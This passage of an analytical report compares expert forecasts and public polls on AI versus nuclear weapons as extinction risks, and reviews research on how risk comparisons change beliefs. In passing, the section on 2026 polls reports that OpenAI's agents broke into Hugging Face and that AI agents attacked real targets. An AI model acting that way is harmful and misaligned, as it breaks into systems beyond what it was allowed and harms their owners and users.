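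Participants' short-range accuracy had almost no correlation with their views of long-term risk, whether from AI or other sources, so the results do not show that the experts were right about AI risk as well. Karger had also found earlier that the participants most and least worried about AI made surprisingly similar short-range forecasts, which can happen in the early years of a steep curve even when people expect very different futures.

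Faster progress could still change the superforecasters' answers. After the tournament, the institute asked 78 of them to suppose that by 2070 cheap AI systems could fully replace human labour, or had changed the economy as profoundly. Their median estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, more than four times as high. The experts' rose from 2% to 6%. If the superforecasters' 2.13% chance of an AI catastrophe rose by the same factor as their extinction estimate, it would exceed 9%, more than twice their nuclear figure, and AI would be ahead at both thresholds. This assumes that the factor also applies to catastrophe and that such AI would leave nuclear risk unchanged, and neither is certain. But anyone who cites the superforecasters to show that nuclear weapons are the more likely source of catastrophe should say that they expected AI to advance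 much more slowly than it has when they gave that answer.

### Forecasts since the tournament

Most newer forecasts cover one hazard at a time. In a 2024 study with the Vienna-based Open Nuclear Network, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 110 nuclear experts and 41 experienced forecasters to estimate the chance that nuclear weapons would kill more than 10 million people by 2045. The experts' median was about 5%, again several times the forecasters' median of about 1%. These figures cannot replace the tournament's 4% and 8%, because 10 million deaths is only about an eightieth of the tournament's threshold for a catastrophe.

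In 2025 the institute began a panel of more than 300 AI specialists who answer questions regularly over several years. The early rounds asked about topics such as AI's abilities and its use at work. The answers can indicate how fast experts expect AI to advance, but not how many people they expect it to kill. To compare AI with nuclear weapons, the institute would need to ask the panel another question using the tournament's definitions.

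Some individuals have given higher estimates. Hinton thought a 10% chance of AI killing everyone by 2040 was not unreasonable, which is about 300 times the superforecasters' 2022 estimate for 2050. Part of the gap is presumably due to how much AI has improved since 2022, and part to comparing one worried scientist with the median of 88 people.

### Are the probabilities too unreliable for policy?

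In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argued that governments should not rely on such figures at all. They noted that a probability can come from past events, as when an insurer counts accidents among similar drivers, or from well-tested theory, as when an astronomer uses physics to calculate the chance of an asteroid strike. Extinction by AI has no similar past events and no such theory, so they concluded that estimates of it rest on personal judgment, which a number makes look like a measurement. They thought governments should choose policies that make sense across a range of estimates, including very low ones.

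Some of the tournament's evidence supports critics of these forecasts. Experts and superforecasters agreed about asteroids and other natural dangers, but their estimates of the risk of AI extinction differed about eightfold. Karger also conceded that track records are little help with rare events. If one person gives an event a 1% chance and another gives it one in a million, and it does not happen, nobody learns who was right. *Extinction Risks from AI* (2024) adds that researchers often cannot gather better evidence without building powerful AI, which would increase the risk they are trying to measure. The objection also applies to nuclear weapons, though less strongly because the record is longer. Superforecasters' and nuclear experts' estimates of extinction risk still differed about sevenfold.

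Molly Hickman, who had worked on the tournament's data, replied in *A case for nuanced risk assessment* that probabilities make forecasters accountable, because other people can check over time who has been right about AI progress. She added that probabilities can be used alongside scenarios and qualitative predictions. Hickman worked for Metaculus, a forecasting platform, so she had an interest in the answer. Her point about accountability is strong for questions that resolve in a few years, but weaker for extinction risk. In the 2025 check, accuracy about the near future gave the institute little indication of whose extinction estimate to trust.

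Another reply is that officials rely on probabilities even when they don't write them down. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) compared AI with the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke apart in 1986 after engineers had warned against launching. Those engineers also had no large statistical trials to support their warning. Doing nothing is itself a choice, so officials have to decide using rough and disputed judgments. An official who puts no money into AI safety has in effect treated the risk as small. AI Futures Project's *AI as profoundly abnormal technology* (2025) likewise rejected the claim in Narayanan and Kapoor's later essay that governments can place some AI risks in a "speculative" category and give them lower priority.

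These replies show that some judgment about likelihood is unavoidable, but not that a median of 0.38% or 3% is a good one, and the odds experiment is a strong reason to doubt the exact figures. Karger's advice is close to Narayanan and Kapoor's. He suggested working through a decision with the superforecasters' numbers and again with the experts', and treating the result as uncertain if it changes. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (Clancy, 2023), for example, asks whether faster science is worth the danger that it helps people create biological disasters. Clancy called the tournament's forecasts the "gold standard" for that danger, and his results differed greatly depending on which group's forecasts he used.

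The superforecasters, the experts and Ord all think AI is more likely than nuclear weapons to cause human extinction by 2100. The experts also think AI is more likely to kill a tenth of humanity by then, but the superforecasters don't.

The institute asked participants how they would divide an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, among the different risks. Superforecasters and experts both gave AI the largest share, even though the superforecasters thought nuclear weapons were more likely to cause a catastrophe. They gave nuclear weapons the largest share only in the survey after the tournament, which asked how to divide $50 billion if nobody were yet spending anything on preventing catastrophes. Hadshar's explanation is that they saw AI as underfunded compared with nuclear risk. That judgment depended on budgets in 2022 and would change if the budgets did, even if the risks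 stayed the same.

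## How the public ranks AI and nuclear war

Unlike the forecasters, the public sees nuclear war as a likelier cause of human extinction than AI. In polls from 2023 to 2025 that asked the same people about both, more respondents pointed to nuclear war, usually by a wide margin.

### Choosing from a list

In August 2025 the polling company YouGov asked 1,128 US adult citizens which of eleven possible causes were "the most likely to cause human extinction", and let them pick up to three. According to YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), 55% picked nuclear war and 16% picked "robots / artificial intelligence". Climate change (34%), a pandemic (26%) and an asteroid (22%) also ranked above AI, which was about level with a volcano or tsunami (15%).

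Six weeks later YouGov repeated the question with 1,101 US citizens, this time after a series of questions about God, the Bible and the end of the world. In *The Rapture* (2025), nuclear war got 51% and AI 12%, each four points lower than before. AI fell from fifth place to seventh, behind a "religious apocalypse". The drops could be due to chance, given the size of the polls, or to the preceding questions. AI's exact place among the lesser threats is therefore unreliable, but nuclear war led it by 39 points both times.

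When people can pick only one cause, nuclear war leads AI by about the same number of percentage points, but AI's share is much smaller. In April 2023 Rethink Priorities, a non-profit research organisation, asked 2,444 US adults for the single most likely cause of human extinction. It estimated that 42% of US adults would choose nuclear war and 4% would choose AI, the lowest share among the five causes it named.

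### Rating each threat separately

When a pollster asks about each threat separately, respondents can express worry about AI without having to choose it over another threat. YouGov asked 1,000 US adult citizens about nine threats this way in April 2023. Nuclear weapons ending humanity at least somewhat concerned 66% of them, and as many were concerned about a world war. A pandemic (53%) and climate change (52%) came next, and AI was fifth with 46%. When YouGov asked how likely each outcome was, 70% called extinction by nuclear weapons at least somewhat likely, and 44% said the same of AI.

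These averages hide large differences between groups. Concern about nuclear weapons did not vary with age, but 60% of adults under 30 were concerned about AI ending humanity, compared with 30% of people aged 65 and over. The youngest adults were therefore almost equally concerned about the two. Among people who often used AI tools, 70% were concerned about nuclear weapons and 63% about AI. Among people who never used AI, the figures were 69% and 37%. Using AI may make people more worried about it, or frequent users may be younger.

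### Naming causes without a list

To avoid suggesting answers with a list, Elsey and Moss (2024), in *British public perception of existential risks*, asked 1,452 British adults to write down the three things most likely to cause human extinction in the next 100 years. The survey ran from July 31 to August 2, 2024. They estimated that 58% of the public would name climate change, 42% nuclear weapons or other weapons of mass destruction, 37% pandemics and 9% AI.

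Climate change came first partly because Elsey and Moss counted people who wrote only "war" separately from people who mentioned nuclear weapons. Together, the two categories covered 75% of the public.

In 2023, 17% of Britons chose AI from a list of causes YouGov gave them, almost twice the share who named it unprompted in Elsey and Moss's survey. The gap is surprising because the unprompted figures should have been higher. Nearly all of Elsey and Moss's respondents named three causes, while YouGov's chose about two on average. Climate change did get a higher figure unprompted, 58% against 38% from the list, but AI did not. Elsey and Moss suggested that people may not think of AI until somebody mentions it, or may think of it but worry about looking silly. If the first explanation is right, a nuclear comparison could raise concern just by mentioning AI, whatever size of risk it implies.

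### How events change the ranking

YouGov has asked Britons about the most likely causes of human extinction since 2016, when 38% chose nuclear war. YouGov (2022) polled 1,747 adults on January 21–23, 2022, and 43% chose nuclear war, one point more than chose climate change. After Russia invaded Ukraine a month later, the share choosing nuclear war rose to 61%, while the shares for every other cause stayed about the same. By 2023, nuclear war had fallen to 55%.

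Respondents had good reason to move in that direction, because the invasion made nuclear war more likely. But an 18-point jump within weeks suggests that many people answer based on what is in the news, even though the question asks about the whole future of humanity.

YouGov (2023) reported that the share of Britons who named AI as a top threat had also risen, by ten points, after years in which AI had attracted little notice. In the meantime, ChatGPT had spread around the world and CAIS had published its statement listing AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The poll cannot separate the effects of these two events.

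Large events do not always have this effect. YouGov found that the share choosing a pandemic rose only from 27% to 30% between 2016 and 2022, although Covid-19 had killed millions. Support for government plans to prepare for a pandemic rose by 11 points to 84%. Perhaps people who had just seen humanity survive a pandemic wanted better preparation for the next one without thinking it would kill everybody.

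### The polls of 2026

No poll from 2026 seems to have published a ranking of AI against nuclear war. A July YouGov (2026) survey of 1,559 US citizens covered both subjects, but its nuclear questions were about particular countries; 85% were concerned about North Korea having nuclear weapons, for example. The latest ranking is probably the one from September 2025, before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face and before the resignations and warnings of September 2026.

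The newer polls show how concern about AI alone has changed. The share of Americans concerned that AI will end the human race was 46% in April 2023. YouGov found that it rose from 37% in March 2025 to 43% that June. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reported that between 2023 and September 2026, concern rose from 42% to 61% among liberals but barely changed among conservatives, going from 45% to 44%. Later that month, YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reported that 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious.

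Other polls found that most Americans had some form of this worry. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reported a poll of 2,064 US adults that Public First carried out for *Politico* on September 13–15. In it, 63% saw at least a moderate risk that advanced AI would eventually destroy humanity, with 17% calling it "almost certain," 20% seeing a significant risk and 26% a moderate one. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on September 30, found that 73% were concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, including 38% who were very concerned.

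Quinnipiac also asked which danger worried people more, and 52% chose people using AI to harm humanity, while 33% chose AI agents acting on their own. Most of the public is thus closer to Gates, who fears bioterrorists with AI tools, than to those who mainly fear that AI systems will escape control. Two people who agree that AI is worse than nuclear weapons may therefore have different dangers in mind.

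The lowest figures came from a poll of 3,008 registered voters on May 29–June 3. The Argument's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) reports that 27% said AI was likely to drive humanity extinct, and 6% put AI among their top two issues. The poll predates the summer's incidents, which may explain part of the gap with Quinnipiac's 73%. Much of the rest probably comes from differences in the questions, since someone who thinks extinction has a 5% chance can be concerned about it, or call it a moderate risk, without thinking it likely.

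### What each question measures

The same hazard ranked first in the polls that covered both, but the gap between the two varied enormously with the wording of the question.

| Poll | Task | Nuclear | AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov, US, April 2023 | Rate concern about each cause | 66% | 46% |
| YouGov, US, April 2023 | Rate likelihood of each cause | 70% | 44% |
| Rethink Priorities, US, April 2023 | Pick the likeliest cause | 42% | 4% |
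| Elsey and Moss, Britain, 2024 | Write down three causes | 42% | 9% |
| YouGov, US, August 2025 | Pick up to three causes | 55% | 16% |

Nuclear war's share is about 1.4 times AI's in the first row and ten times AI's in the third, although both polls took place in the same month.

Asking people for the most likely cause of extinction shows only which cause they rank first. If everyone in a country put the chance of extinction at 10% for nuclear war and 9% for AI, the poll would show 100% for nuclear war and none for AI. So people may fear AI a great deal even if few of them name it. Limiting how many causes respondents can choose can also distort differences between groups. In August 2025, 18% of Republicans and 12% of Democrats picked AI, which seems to contradict the partisan split of 2026. But 56% of Democrats picked climate change, against 12% of Republicans, so Democrats may have had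 less room for AI among their three choices. Elsey and Moss suggested the same explanation for why British voters for Reform UK, a right-wing party, were the most likely to name AI.

Rethink Priorities pointed out that people asked how concerned they are may be reporting how probable the outcome is, how bad it would be, or how anxious they feel. When it asked instead how much people worried about the negative effects of AI in their daily lives, it estimated that 72% worried only a little or not at all.

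Naming a threat also seems to increase concern about it. Early in its April 2023 poll, YouGov asked about the end of the human race without mentioning a cause, and 43% were concerned. Later in the poll, 66% were concerned that nuclear weapons would cause it. These answers are inconsistent, since anyone who fears that nuclear weapons will end humanity should also fear the end of humanity. This effect matters less for the comparison between AI and nuclear weapons than it does for the separate figures, because the pollster names both threats.

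How likely people think extinction is depends on the period they consider. In the YouGov poll, which set no deadline, 44% thought AI was at least somewhat likely to end humanity. Rethink Priorities asked about fixed periods and estimated that 9% thought extinction by AI was at least moderately likely within ten years, and 22% within fifty. The scales differ slightly, but someone thinking of the next million years can reasonably call extinction more likely than someone thinking of the next ten. Nuclear war may rank higher because people think about the near future when they judge it. In a November 2025 YouGov survey reported in Yeni Şafak's *Nearly half of Americans fear nuclear war within next decade* (2025), 46% of Americans expected a nuclear war involving their country within ten years. Some of those who call nuclear war the most likely cause of extinction may mean only that they think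 such a war is likely.

The "top issue" question measures what voters want politicians to deal with, and AI competes with prices, healthcare and immigration. In The Argument's poll, 27% of voters thought extinction was likely, and 25% thought so but left AI out of their top two issues. Only about 2% therefore thought extinction was likely and put AI in their top two. Most of the 6% who put AI in their top two must have had other reasons, probably jobs or children's use of chatbots. Nuclear war might do no better on this question, even though it comes first on the others.

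An older survey separated likelihood from severity, as Kaplan and Garrick's definition of risk requires. In 2018 the research centre GovAI asked 2,000 Americans about global risks, showing each person five of them. *Topline questionnaire* reports the answers as ranges of probability. Using the midpoint of each range, people on average gave a 44% chance that AI would have harmful consequences within ten years and a 48% chance that someone would use weapons of mass destruction. The ratings differed far more on severity, with 15% saying the harm from AI would be "catastrophic" and 38% saying so of the weapons. But GovAI described the weapons as "killing large numbers of people" and AI only as causing "widespread harm", so respondents were judging events of different sizes.

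### Whether hearing a comparison changes anyone's mind

None of these polls can show whether nuclear comparisons affect beliefs. Americans were more worried about AI in September 2026 than a year earlier. Musk and Gates made their comparisons that month, but AI agents had also attacked real targets and Amodei had called for a slowdown. Surveys that ask whether people agree with the CAIS statement have the same limitation, because they don't record what people thought before reading the comparison.

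Someone who ranks nuclear war first and then hears that AI is worse could fear AI more, fear nuclear war less, or trust the speaker less. Losing trust is a real possibility when the speaker runs an AI company. In the *Politico* poll, about half thought that AI leaders who warn of human extinction believe what they say, and 26% thought the warnings were marketing. Quinnipiac found that 74% had little or no trust in these leaders.

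In April 2023, YouGov tested whether a warning would change support for a six-month pause in some AI development. It randomly divided its sample into three groups. In the group that read only the question, 57% supported a pause. Support was 61% in a second group, which first read that more than 1,000 technology leaders had called for a pause because of "profound risks to society and humanity", and 60% in a third, which also read the critics' reply. The warning made little difference, but each group had only about 330 people, so YouGov could easily have missed an effect of five points. The warning also did not mention nuclear weapons.

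## Experiments on risk comparisons for ordinary hazards

An experiment can show what a comparison does to beliefs, because the researcher decides who reads it. Researchers have run such experiments since about 1990, mostly on factory emissions, asbestos and drinking water. They started because companies and officials kept using comparisons to calm people. A plant manager would tell worried neighbours that the factory's fumes were less dangerous than the cigarettes they smoked or the drive to the meeting.

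Slovic, Kraus and Covello (1990), in *What Should We Know about Making Risk Comparisons?*, noted that experts had been recommending comparisons of unrelated risks for more than 25 years. But after Lord Rothschild, a British scientist, promoted such comparisons on the BBC in 1978, an editorial in *Nature* called them "the kindergarten of risk".

The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff explained why companies use risk comparisons in *Risk Perception and Communication Unplugged* (1995). Newcomers to a risk controversy tend to think it is enough to get the numbers right. When that fails, they publish the numbers, then explain them, and then try to show people that they already accept similar risks. Fischhoff thought most such comparisons proved little, since people can sensibly accept a large risk that brings large benefits and refuse a small one that brings none. He also distrusted the choice of examples,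 because the speaker usually promotes the technology and picks an everyday activity that makes it look safe. Speakers who fail to persuade often conclude that the public wants zero risk, but Fischhoff found little evidence for this.

### What makes a risk feel serious

People judge a risk by more than the number of deaths. In 1978 Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and three colleagues asked members of the League of Women Voters in Oregon, and their husbands, about 30 activities and technologies, from vaccinations to handguns. Participants scored each one on nine characteristics, such as whether people take the risk voluntarily and whether it kills people one at a time or many at once.

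The scores fell into two clusters, which Fischhoff and colleagues called dread and unknown risk. Dread combined the potential for catastrophe, the likelihood that an accident would be fatal and a gut feeling of fear, and later studies added a lack of control. Unknown risk described hazards that are new, that people do not choose, whose effects are delayed, and that neither scientists nor the people exposed fully understand.

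Fox-Glassman and Weber (2016), in *What makes risk acceptable?*, repeated the study with 83 Americans recruited online in 2013. The ranking of the 30 risks had hardly changed in 35 years, and dread influenced it more than before. Participants gave nuclear power an average risk score of 64, second only to handguns, and gave motor vehicles 50, even though they were asked to consider the risk of dying and cars kill far more people. The list included neither AI nor nuclear weapons.

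Fischhoff did not think such answers showed ignorance. Laypeople and experts may agree on how many people a technology kills in an average year and still disagree about its risk, possibly because laypeople give more weight to its potential for catastrophe, meaning the highest death tolls on an exceedance curve. Scientists can study how large a catastrophe might be, but how much it should count is a question of values.

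Peter Sandman, a consultant who advised companies and agencies on disputes about risk, divided risk into "hazard" and "outrage". He used "hazard" more narrowly than usual, to mean how bad an outcome is multiplied by how likely it is. "Outrage" covers everything else that upsets people, such as distrust of the authorities or having no say in a decision.

Sandman, Miller and colleagues tested whether public outrage makes a risk seem greater in *Agency Communication, Community Outrage, and Perception of Risk* (1993), using invented news stories about a local risk. In the first two of three experiments, some readers got a story about an angry, distrustful public meeting and others got one about a calm meeting. The facts about the risk were identical, but readers of the angry version rated it as greater. The effect was clear when the two meetings differed sharply and readers gave their ratings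 from memory, but much weaker in some other conditions. Sandman later acknowledged that his belief in the power of outrage rested on two decades of consulting and "a scant handful" of studies.

### The 1988 manual

In the late 1980s new American laws were forcing chemical companies to disclose more about what their plants released. The companies' trade association commissioned Vincent Covello, Slovic and Sandman to write a guide for plant managers, *Risk Communication, Risk Statistics, and Risk Comparisons* (1988). According to Sandman, the association mainly wanted tables of risk figures that managers could quote, and the three wrote the rest of the manual to soften the tables.

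The chapter on comparisons, which includes *Purposes for Providing Risk Comparisons*, sorts 14 kinds of comparison into five ranks, from most to least acceptable.

| Rank | Kinds of comparison |
|---|---|
| 1 | The same risk at two different times; a risk and an official standard; different estimates of the same risk |
| 2 | Doing something and not doing it; alternative solutions to one problem; the same risk in other places |
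| 3 | Average risk and peak risk; one source of a harm and all sources of that harm |
| 4 | Risk and cost; risk and benefit; workers' risk and neighbours' risk; other risks from the same source; other causes of the same disease |
| 5 | Unrelated risks |

Covello and colleagues illustrated the ranks with an imaginary manager of a plant that makes ethylene oxide, a gas that hospitals use to sterilise instruments. A risk assessment has found that the plant's emissions may cause 0.007 extra cancers among 3,500 people. The manager would make a first-rank comparison by saying that the risk is 40 per cent lower than a year ago, when the plant installed new equipment, and a fifth-rank comparison by saying that residents are at least 140 times more likely to die from lightning.

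The comparisons are ranked by how much trust they require. Neighbours have good reason to suspect that a company wants to play down its risks, but Covello and colleagues thought they would still learn from a comparison if they believed the manager respected their right to decide what was acceptable. Comparing this year's emissions with last year's leaves that decision to them. Comparing emissions with driving seems to imply that anyone who drives has given up the right to object to the plant, which Covello and colleagues called a false argument. They thought it would be at least as bad to tell mothers that the plant was safer than the peanut butter they fed their children, which can contain traces of a natural poison.

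The manual did not forbid fifth-rank comparisons, but it advised managers who had to use one to admit first that it was like comparing apples and oranges, and to explain that it was meant only to put the size of the risk in context. Covello and colleagues also noted that a company might sometimes need a comparison to show that a risk was large. In that case, they advised, the company should say plainly that the risk was large and concentrate on what it was doing about it.

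### Tests of the ranking

Covello and colleagues had based the ranking on experience. Roth, Morgan and colleagues (1990) tested it in *What Do We Know About Making Risk Comparisons?* by showing four diverse groups of people 14 example statements from the manual, one for each kind of comparison. Participants imagined that a friend managed the ethylene oxide plant in another town and wanted advice on a talk to residents. They rated each statement on seven measures, including its clarity and whether it would build trust.

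Roth and colleagues found no correlation between the manual's ranking and any of the seven measures. If the manual was right, the ratings should have fallen from the first rank to the fifth, but even the comparison of unrelated risks was rated fairly well.

Slovic and Covello, two of the manual's three authors, replied with their colleague Nancy Kraus. They conceded that critics might have been too hard on comparisons of unrelated risks, but they gave two reasons to be careful. The scenario was calm and friendly, while real plant managers often face angry or distrustful people. The manual's fifth-rank example also contained the apology about apples and oranges, which most real comparisons lack, and they suspected that the apology was why the example had done well.

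Branden Johnson, a researcher at New Jersey's environmental agency, tested the objection about calm scenarios in *Are Some Risk Comparisons More Effective Under Conflict?* (2003). He gave the same statements to more than 200 residents of the state. Some read the original scenario, and others read one in which the plant was in their own town, its safety was in dispute, and they did not know the manager. The ratings did not match the manual's ranking in either group. This was also true of people who said that the scenario made them angry, that they lived near industry or that they often worried about pollution. More than half of the ratings were positive, and individuals differed so much that Johnson doubted whether any single ranking could describe the public.

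In *Risk Comparisons, Conflict, and Risk Acceptability Claims*, Johnson (2004) tested the claim that comparisons offend people by telling them what to accept. He showed ten comparisons to 303 New Jersey residents, and for some of them added the sentence "So our factory's risks should be acceptable to you." He also took out material that did not compare risks, such as promises to reduce emissions, in case it had blurred the earlier results. The ratings still did not follow the ranking, and the added sentence did not lower them. People who did not see the sentence were just as likely to think the manager wanted them to accept the risk. However, people who read about a conflict and also saw the sentence found the factory's risk less acceptable than people who read the calm version.

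These results cast serious doubt on the manual's ranking, but they don't prove that all comparisons are equally good. With 14 statements, a correlation has to exceed about 0.5 to be statistically significant, so the tests could have missed a weaker relationship. Each kind of comparison also had only one example, so a well-written example of a bad kind might have done better than a clumsy one of a good kind.

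Participants were also reading about an imaginary factory, and people may react differently in a group discussion. *Public Reactions to Risk Comparisons* (Johnson, 2003), a summary of Johnson's research for the state, describes two focus groups with 22 people in all. Without prompting, participants objected to comparisons of industrial risks with smoking or driving. They were uneasy or hostile about comparisons involving business and government decisions because they felt they had no control over them. They did want comparisons that would help with their own choices, such as between tap water and bottled water.

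The most realistic test concerned food after the 2011 accident at the Fukushima nuclear plant in Japan. *Evaluation of Risk Perception and Risk-Comparison Information Regarding Dietary Radionuclides* compared several ways of explaining the danger from radioactive material in food. Comparing the cancer risk from radiation with the risk from smoking improved people's knowledge, including among those who dreaded radiation most. Contrary to what the manual would have predicted, it didn't make them doubt the information or accuse the authorities of manipulation. But a comparison that used research on a dose of 100 millisieverts risked confusing people who found radiation most mysterious.

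Smoking is the manual's classic example of a bad comparison, so the Japanese result is further evidence against the ranking. It is an imperfect test, though, because smoking and radiation both cause cancer, and the manual puts comparisons between causes of the same disease in the fourth rank.

### How much comparisons change beliefs

A reader can approve of a comparison without changing their mind. Slovic and colleagues measured beliefs directly in an experiment published with their reply to Roth. They recruited 117 people through a community newspaper to act as jurors in an invented trial of a company that supplied asbestos insulation to a school. All the jurors read that three years at the school added 0.23 deaths per million students over a lifetime, or about one in four million.

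One group got no further information. A second group saw a table of other lifetime risks, including 88,000 deaths per million people from smoking a pack a day for 20 years, 170 from a daily diet drink containing saccharin and 11 from eating peanut butter. An expert for the company explained the table and said he would happily send his own family to the school. A third group saw all of this and then read a reply from an expert for the school.

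| What the jurors read | Jurors | Average risk rating (1 to 7) | Found the company guilty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Background only | 30 | 3.53 | 54% |
| Background and comparison | 27 | 2.48 | 30% |
| Background, comparison and criticism | 60 | 3.53 | 52% |

The comparison lowered the average rating by about a point, and the criticism cancelled the whole effect. The 30 people who had seen only the background then looked at the table too, and 21 of them lowered their ratings while none raised them. Only two changed their verdict from guilty to not guilty.

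The school's expert accepted that the risk might be very low, but said that the figure relied on average readings and could miss peaks during repairs. She also argued that accepting one risk doesn't oblige anyone to accept a smaller one, that the asbestos brought no benefit to justify it, and that the children had not chosen to be exposed. Slovic and colleagues thought it remarkable that such a short reply could cancel the effect of a table showing the risk to be minuscule. They stressed that the trial was artificial and the arguments brief. The main effect also rests on only 27 jurors.

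Johnson repeated the trial with the same materials in *Stability and Inoculation of Risk Comparisons' Effects Under Conflict* (2002). The comparison lowered the ratings of risk and guilt, and the criticism raised them again, but both effects were much smaller than in the original trial, and most people's judgments did not change. His participants, whose average age was 52, were also less concerned about the asbestos at the start.

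Johnson added a version that used inoculation, in which people hear a criticism and its rebuttal before an opponent raises it. The company's expert mentioned the likely objections to his comparison and argued that they were wrong, irrelevant or unavoidable. When the school's expert then raised them, they had little or no effect.

General beliefs had more influence than either expert. People who thought that any exposure to a carcinogen leads to cancer judged the company harshly whatever they had read. Johnson (2004), in *Varying Risk Comparison Elements*, measured the influence of beliefs with 309 people and the same trial. Concern about asbestos and beliefs about cancer explained 33% of the variation in how dangerous people judged the situation to be. Adding age, income, other personal details and every feature of the comparisons raised this only to 36%.

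Risk comparisons also had weak effects outside the courtroom. The manual puts comparisons with government standards in its first rank, and companies use them constantly. *How Reassuring are Risk Comparisons to Pollution Standards and Emission Limits?* (Johnson and Chess, 2003) surveyed people living within a mile of New Jersey factories and found that such comparisons reassured perhaps half of them. When the researchers described a chemical in drinking water, people were very concerned both when the level in the source was just above the standard and when it was just below. In another experiment, customers thought better of their tap water after seeing how it compared with other towns' water, but remained just as concerned about its safety.

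Johnson concluded that people like comparisons and find them informative, but a single brief one rarely changes their views much. He thought comparisons would work best if people heard them often and from several sources they trusted. Citizens were also far more interested in what someone was doing about a risk than in its size.

### What carries over to AI and nuclear weapons

These studies mostly compared a small, measured risk with a larger one so that the people responsible for the smaller risk could reassure the public. Musk and Gates compared a disputed risk with a dreaded one to alarm people. Officials have also used comparisons to alarm people, for example about radon, a radioactive gas that seeps into houses. But scientists can measure radon in a basement and count lung cancers, and they can't make similar measurements for an AI catastrophe.

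The manual's main objection to comparing unrelated risks is that residents resent a plant manager who seems to tell them they have no right to complain. That objection doesn't apply when Gates says people should worry more. Sandman (1993), in *Is This a Good Risk Comparison?*, advised speakers to check whether the risk they chose for comparison caused less outrage than the one under discussion, perhaps because it was natural, voluntary or familiar. Nuclear weapons probably cause more outrage than AI, so the nuclear comparison passes this test. Listeners are more likely to reject it because they think the speaker is exaggerating or has something to sell, as some Americans already suspect of AI leaders.

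Critics would probably find the nuclear comparison even easier to attack than the asbestos table. The school's expert could fault the asbestos figure only for possibly missing some peaks, while critics of an AI estimate can point out how far superforecasters and AI experts disagree. Her point about benefits also applies to the nuclear comparison, since many people get more from AI than from nuclear weapons, but her point about consent doesn't, because hardly anyone chooses to be exposed to either catastrophe. She also argued that accepting one risk doesn't commit people to accepting a smaller one, and critics could similarly argue that a larger risk doesn't automatically deserve more money. People may hold on to a fear more firmly than to a reassurance, so it is unknown whether criticism would undo an alarming comparison as easily as a reassuring one.

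The inoculation result is encouraging for speakers who mention the weak points of their comparison in advance. But it comes from one experiment, in which people read the claim, the rebuttal and the criticism within minutes of one another. People hear objections to the nuclear comparison over months and from many others, including prominent scientists.

The size of an AI catastrophe may also matter less to listeners than speakers expect. In four experiments, *The Risks We Dread* told randomly chosen groups that a disease, a leak of poisonous fumes or an earthquake would kill 10, 100 or 1,000 people in their town. People were more afraid of 100 deaths than of 10, but no more afraid of 1,000 than of 100. In the first experiment, fear was 1.4 points higher for 100 deaths than for 10, on a scale from 0 to 10. These tolls are far smaller than a nuclear war's, so the result may not hold at that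 scale. If it does, telling people that AI could kill more than nuclear weapons would add little fear, because they already imagine nuclear war as about as frightening as anything can be.

The comparison might still work by transferring some of the dread of nuclear war to AI. Covello and colleagues listed 18 factors that raise or lower public concern, and AI and nuclear war share several, including the potential for catastrophe and the lack of personal control. Nuclear war inspires more dread because people have seen photographs of Hiroshima, and a chatbot does not inspire horror by itself. AI is less well understood, though it is becoming more familiar as people use it at work.

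A risk comparison may also affect what people think should be done. Bostrom (2008), in *Lead is like mercury*, reviewed interviews and surveys about lead paint, climate change and smallpox, and found that people used other risks to reason about each hazard. Those who thought of lead paint as like mercury judged the ways of testing for it and removing it differently from those who thought of it as like radon. Similarly, someone who hears that AI is like nuclear weapons may infer that it needs inspectors and treaties. That could be misleading, because a published AI model is much easier to copy than a warhead.

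Comparisons can also affect how people see a technology's benefits. In Johnson's study of acceptability claims, reading the comparisons did not significantly lower people's estimates of the factory's risk, but it raised their estimates of its benefits. This fits a pattern that *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (2024) describes across several technologies, in which people tend to see those they find useful as safe and those they find risky as less useful. An alarming comparison could therefore make AI seem less useful without making it seem more dangerous, and a researcher who asked only about risk would miss the change.

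In *How to Do Risk Comparisons*, Sandman (2004) suggested two ways to make comparisons more informative. A speaker can say that one risk is worse than another in some ways and less bad in others, or place it between a smaller risk and a larger one. He recommended this to speakers whose reassurances had sounded patronising. In Johnson's asbestos experiment with 309 people, comparisons on several dimensions, such as deaths, injuries and illnesses, made people more negative about the asbestos. A careful account of how AI and nuclear weapons differ might therefore be both fairer and more alarming than a slogan.

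The finding most likely to carry over to AI is that existing beliefs matter more than any one message. Views of AI may be easier to change than views of cancer because they are newer. The rise in concern among American liberals since 2023 fits this, but conservatives had the same chance to hear the warnings and became no more worried. If Johnson is right about repetition, a single exposure in an experiment will understate the effect of years of nuclear comparisons. Many participants will already have heard Musk's version, so the experiment can measure only what one more repetition adds.

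## Tests of AI warnings that mention nuclear war

Researchers have polled the public on the exact wording of the CAIS statement more often than on that of any other nuclear comparison. On June 2–3, 2023, three days after CAIS published the statement, Rethink Priorities asked 2,407 US adults whether they agreed with it and whether they supported it. It estimated that 59% of Americans agreed and 26% disagreed, while 58% supported it and 22% opposed it. Adults under 25 were the most likely to disagree, but a majority of every age group agreed.

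Few of the people who agreed with the statement in June can have thought AI was as likely as nuclear war to destroy humanity. In Rethink Priorities' April poll, about ten times as many Americans chose nuclear war as chose AI when asked for the most likely cause of extinction. Those who agreed in June probably read the statement as a claim about priority, or paid little attention to its second half. The June poll also asked for the chance that AI would cause extinction by 2100. The median answer was 15%, but the most common was about 1%, and 13% of people said zero. Rethink Priorities warned that people who agree with the statement may not support specific policies, and that people who reject the comparison may still support some of them.

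The organisation had also asked about worry in April, before CAIS published the statement, so comparing the two polls gives a weak test of whether the statement itself worried people. The share who worried only a little or not at all about AI's effects on their daily lives fell from 72% in April to 68% in June. A randomly chosen person from the June poll had a 52% chance of being more worried than one from the April poll, where 50% would mean no change. The test is weak because the statement had been public for only three days by the June poll, and many respondents may not have heard of it.

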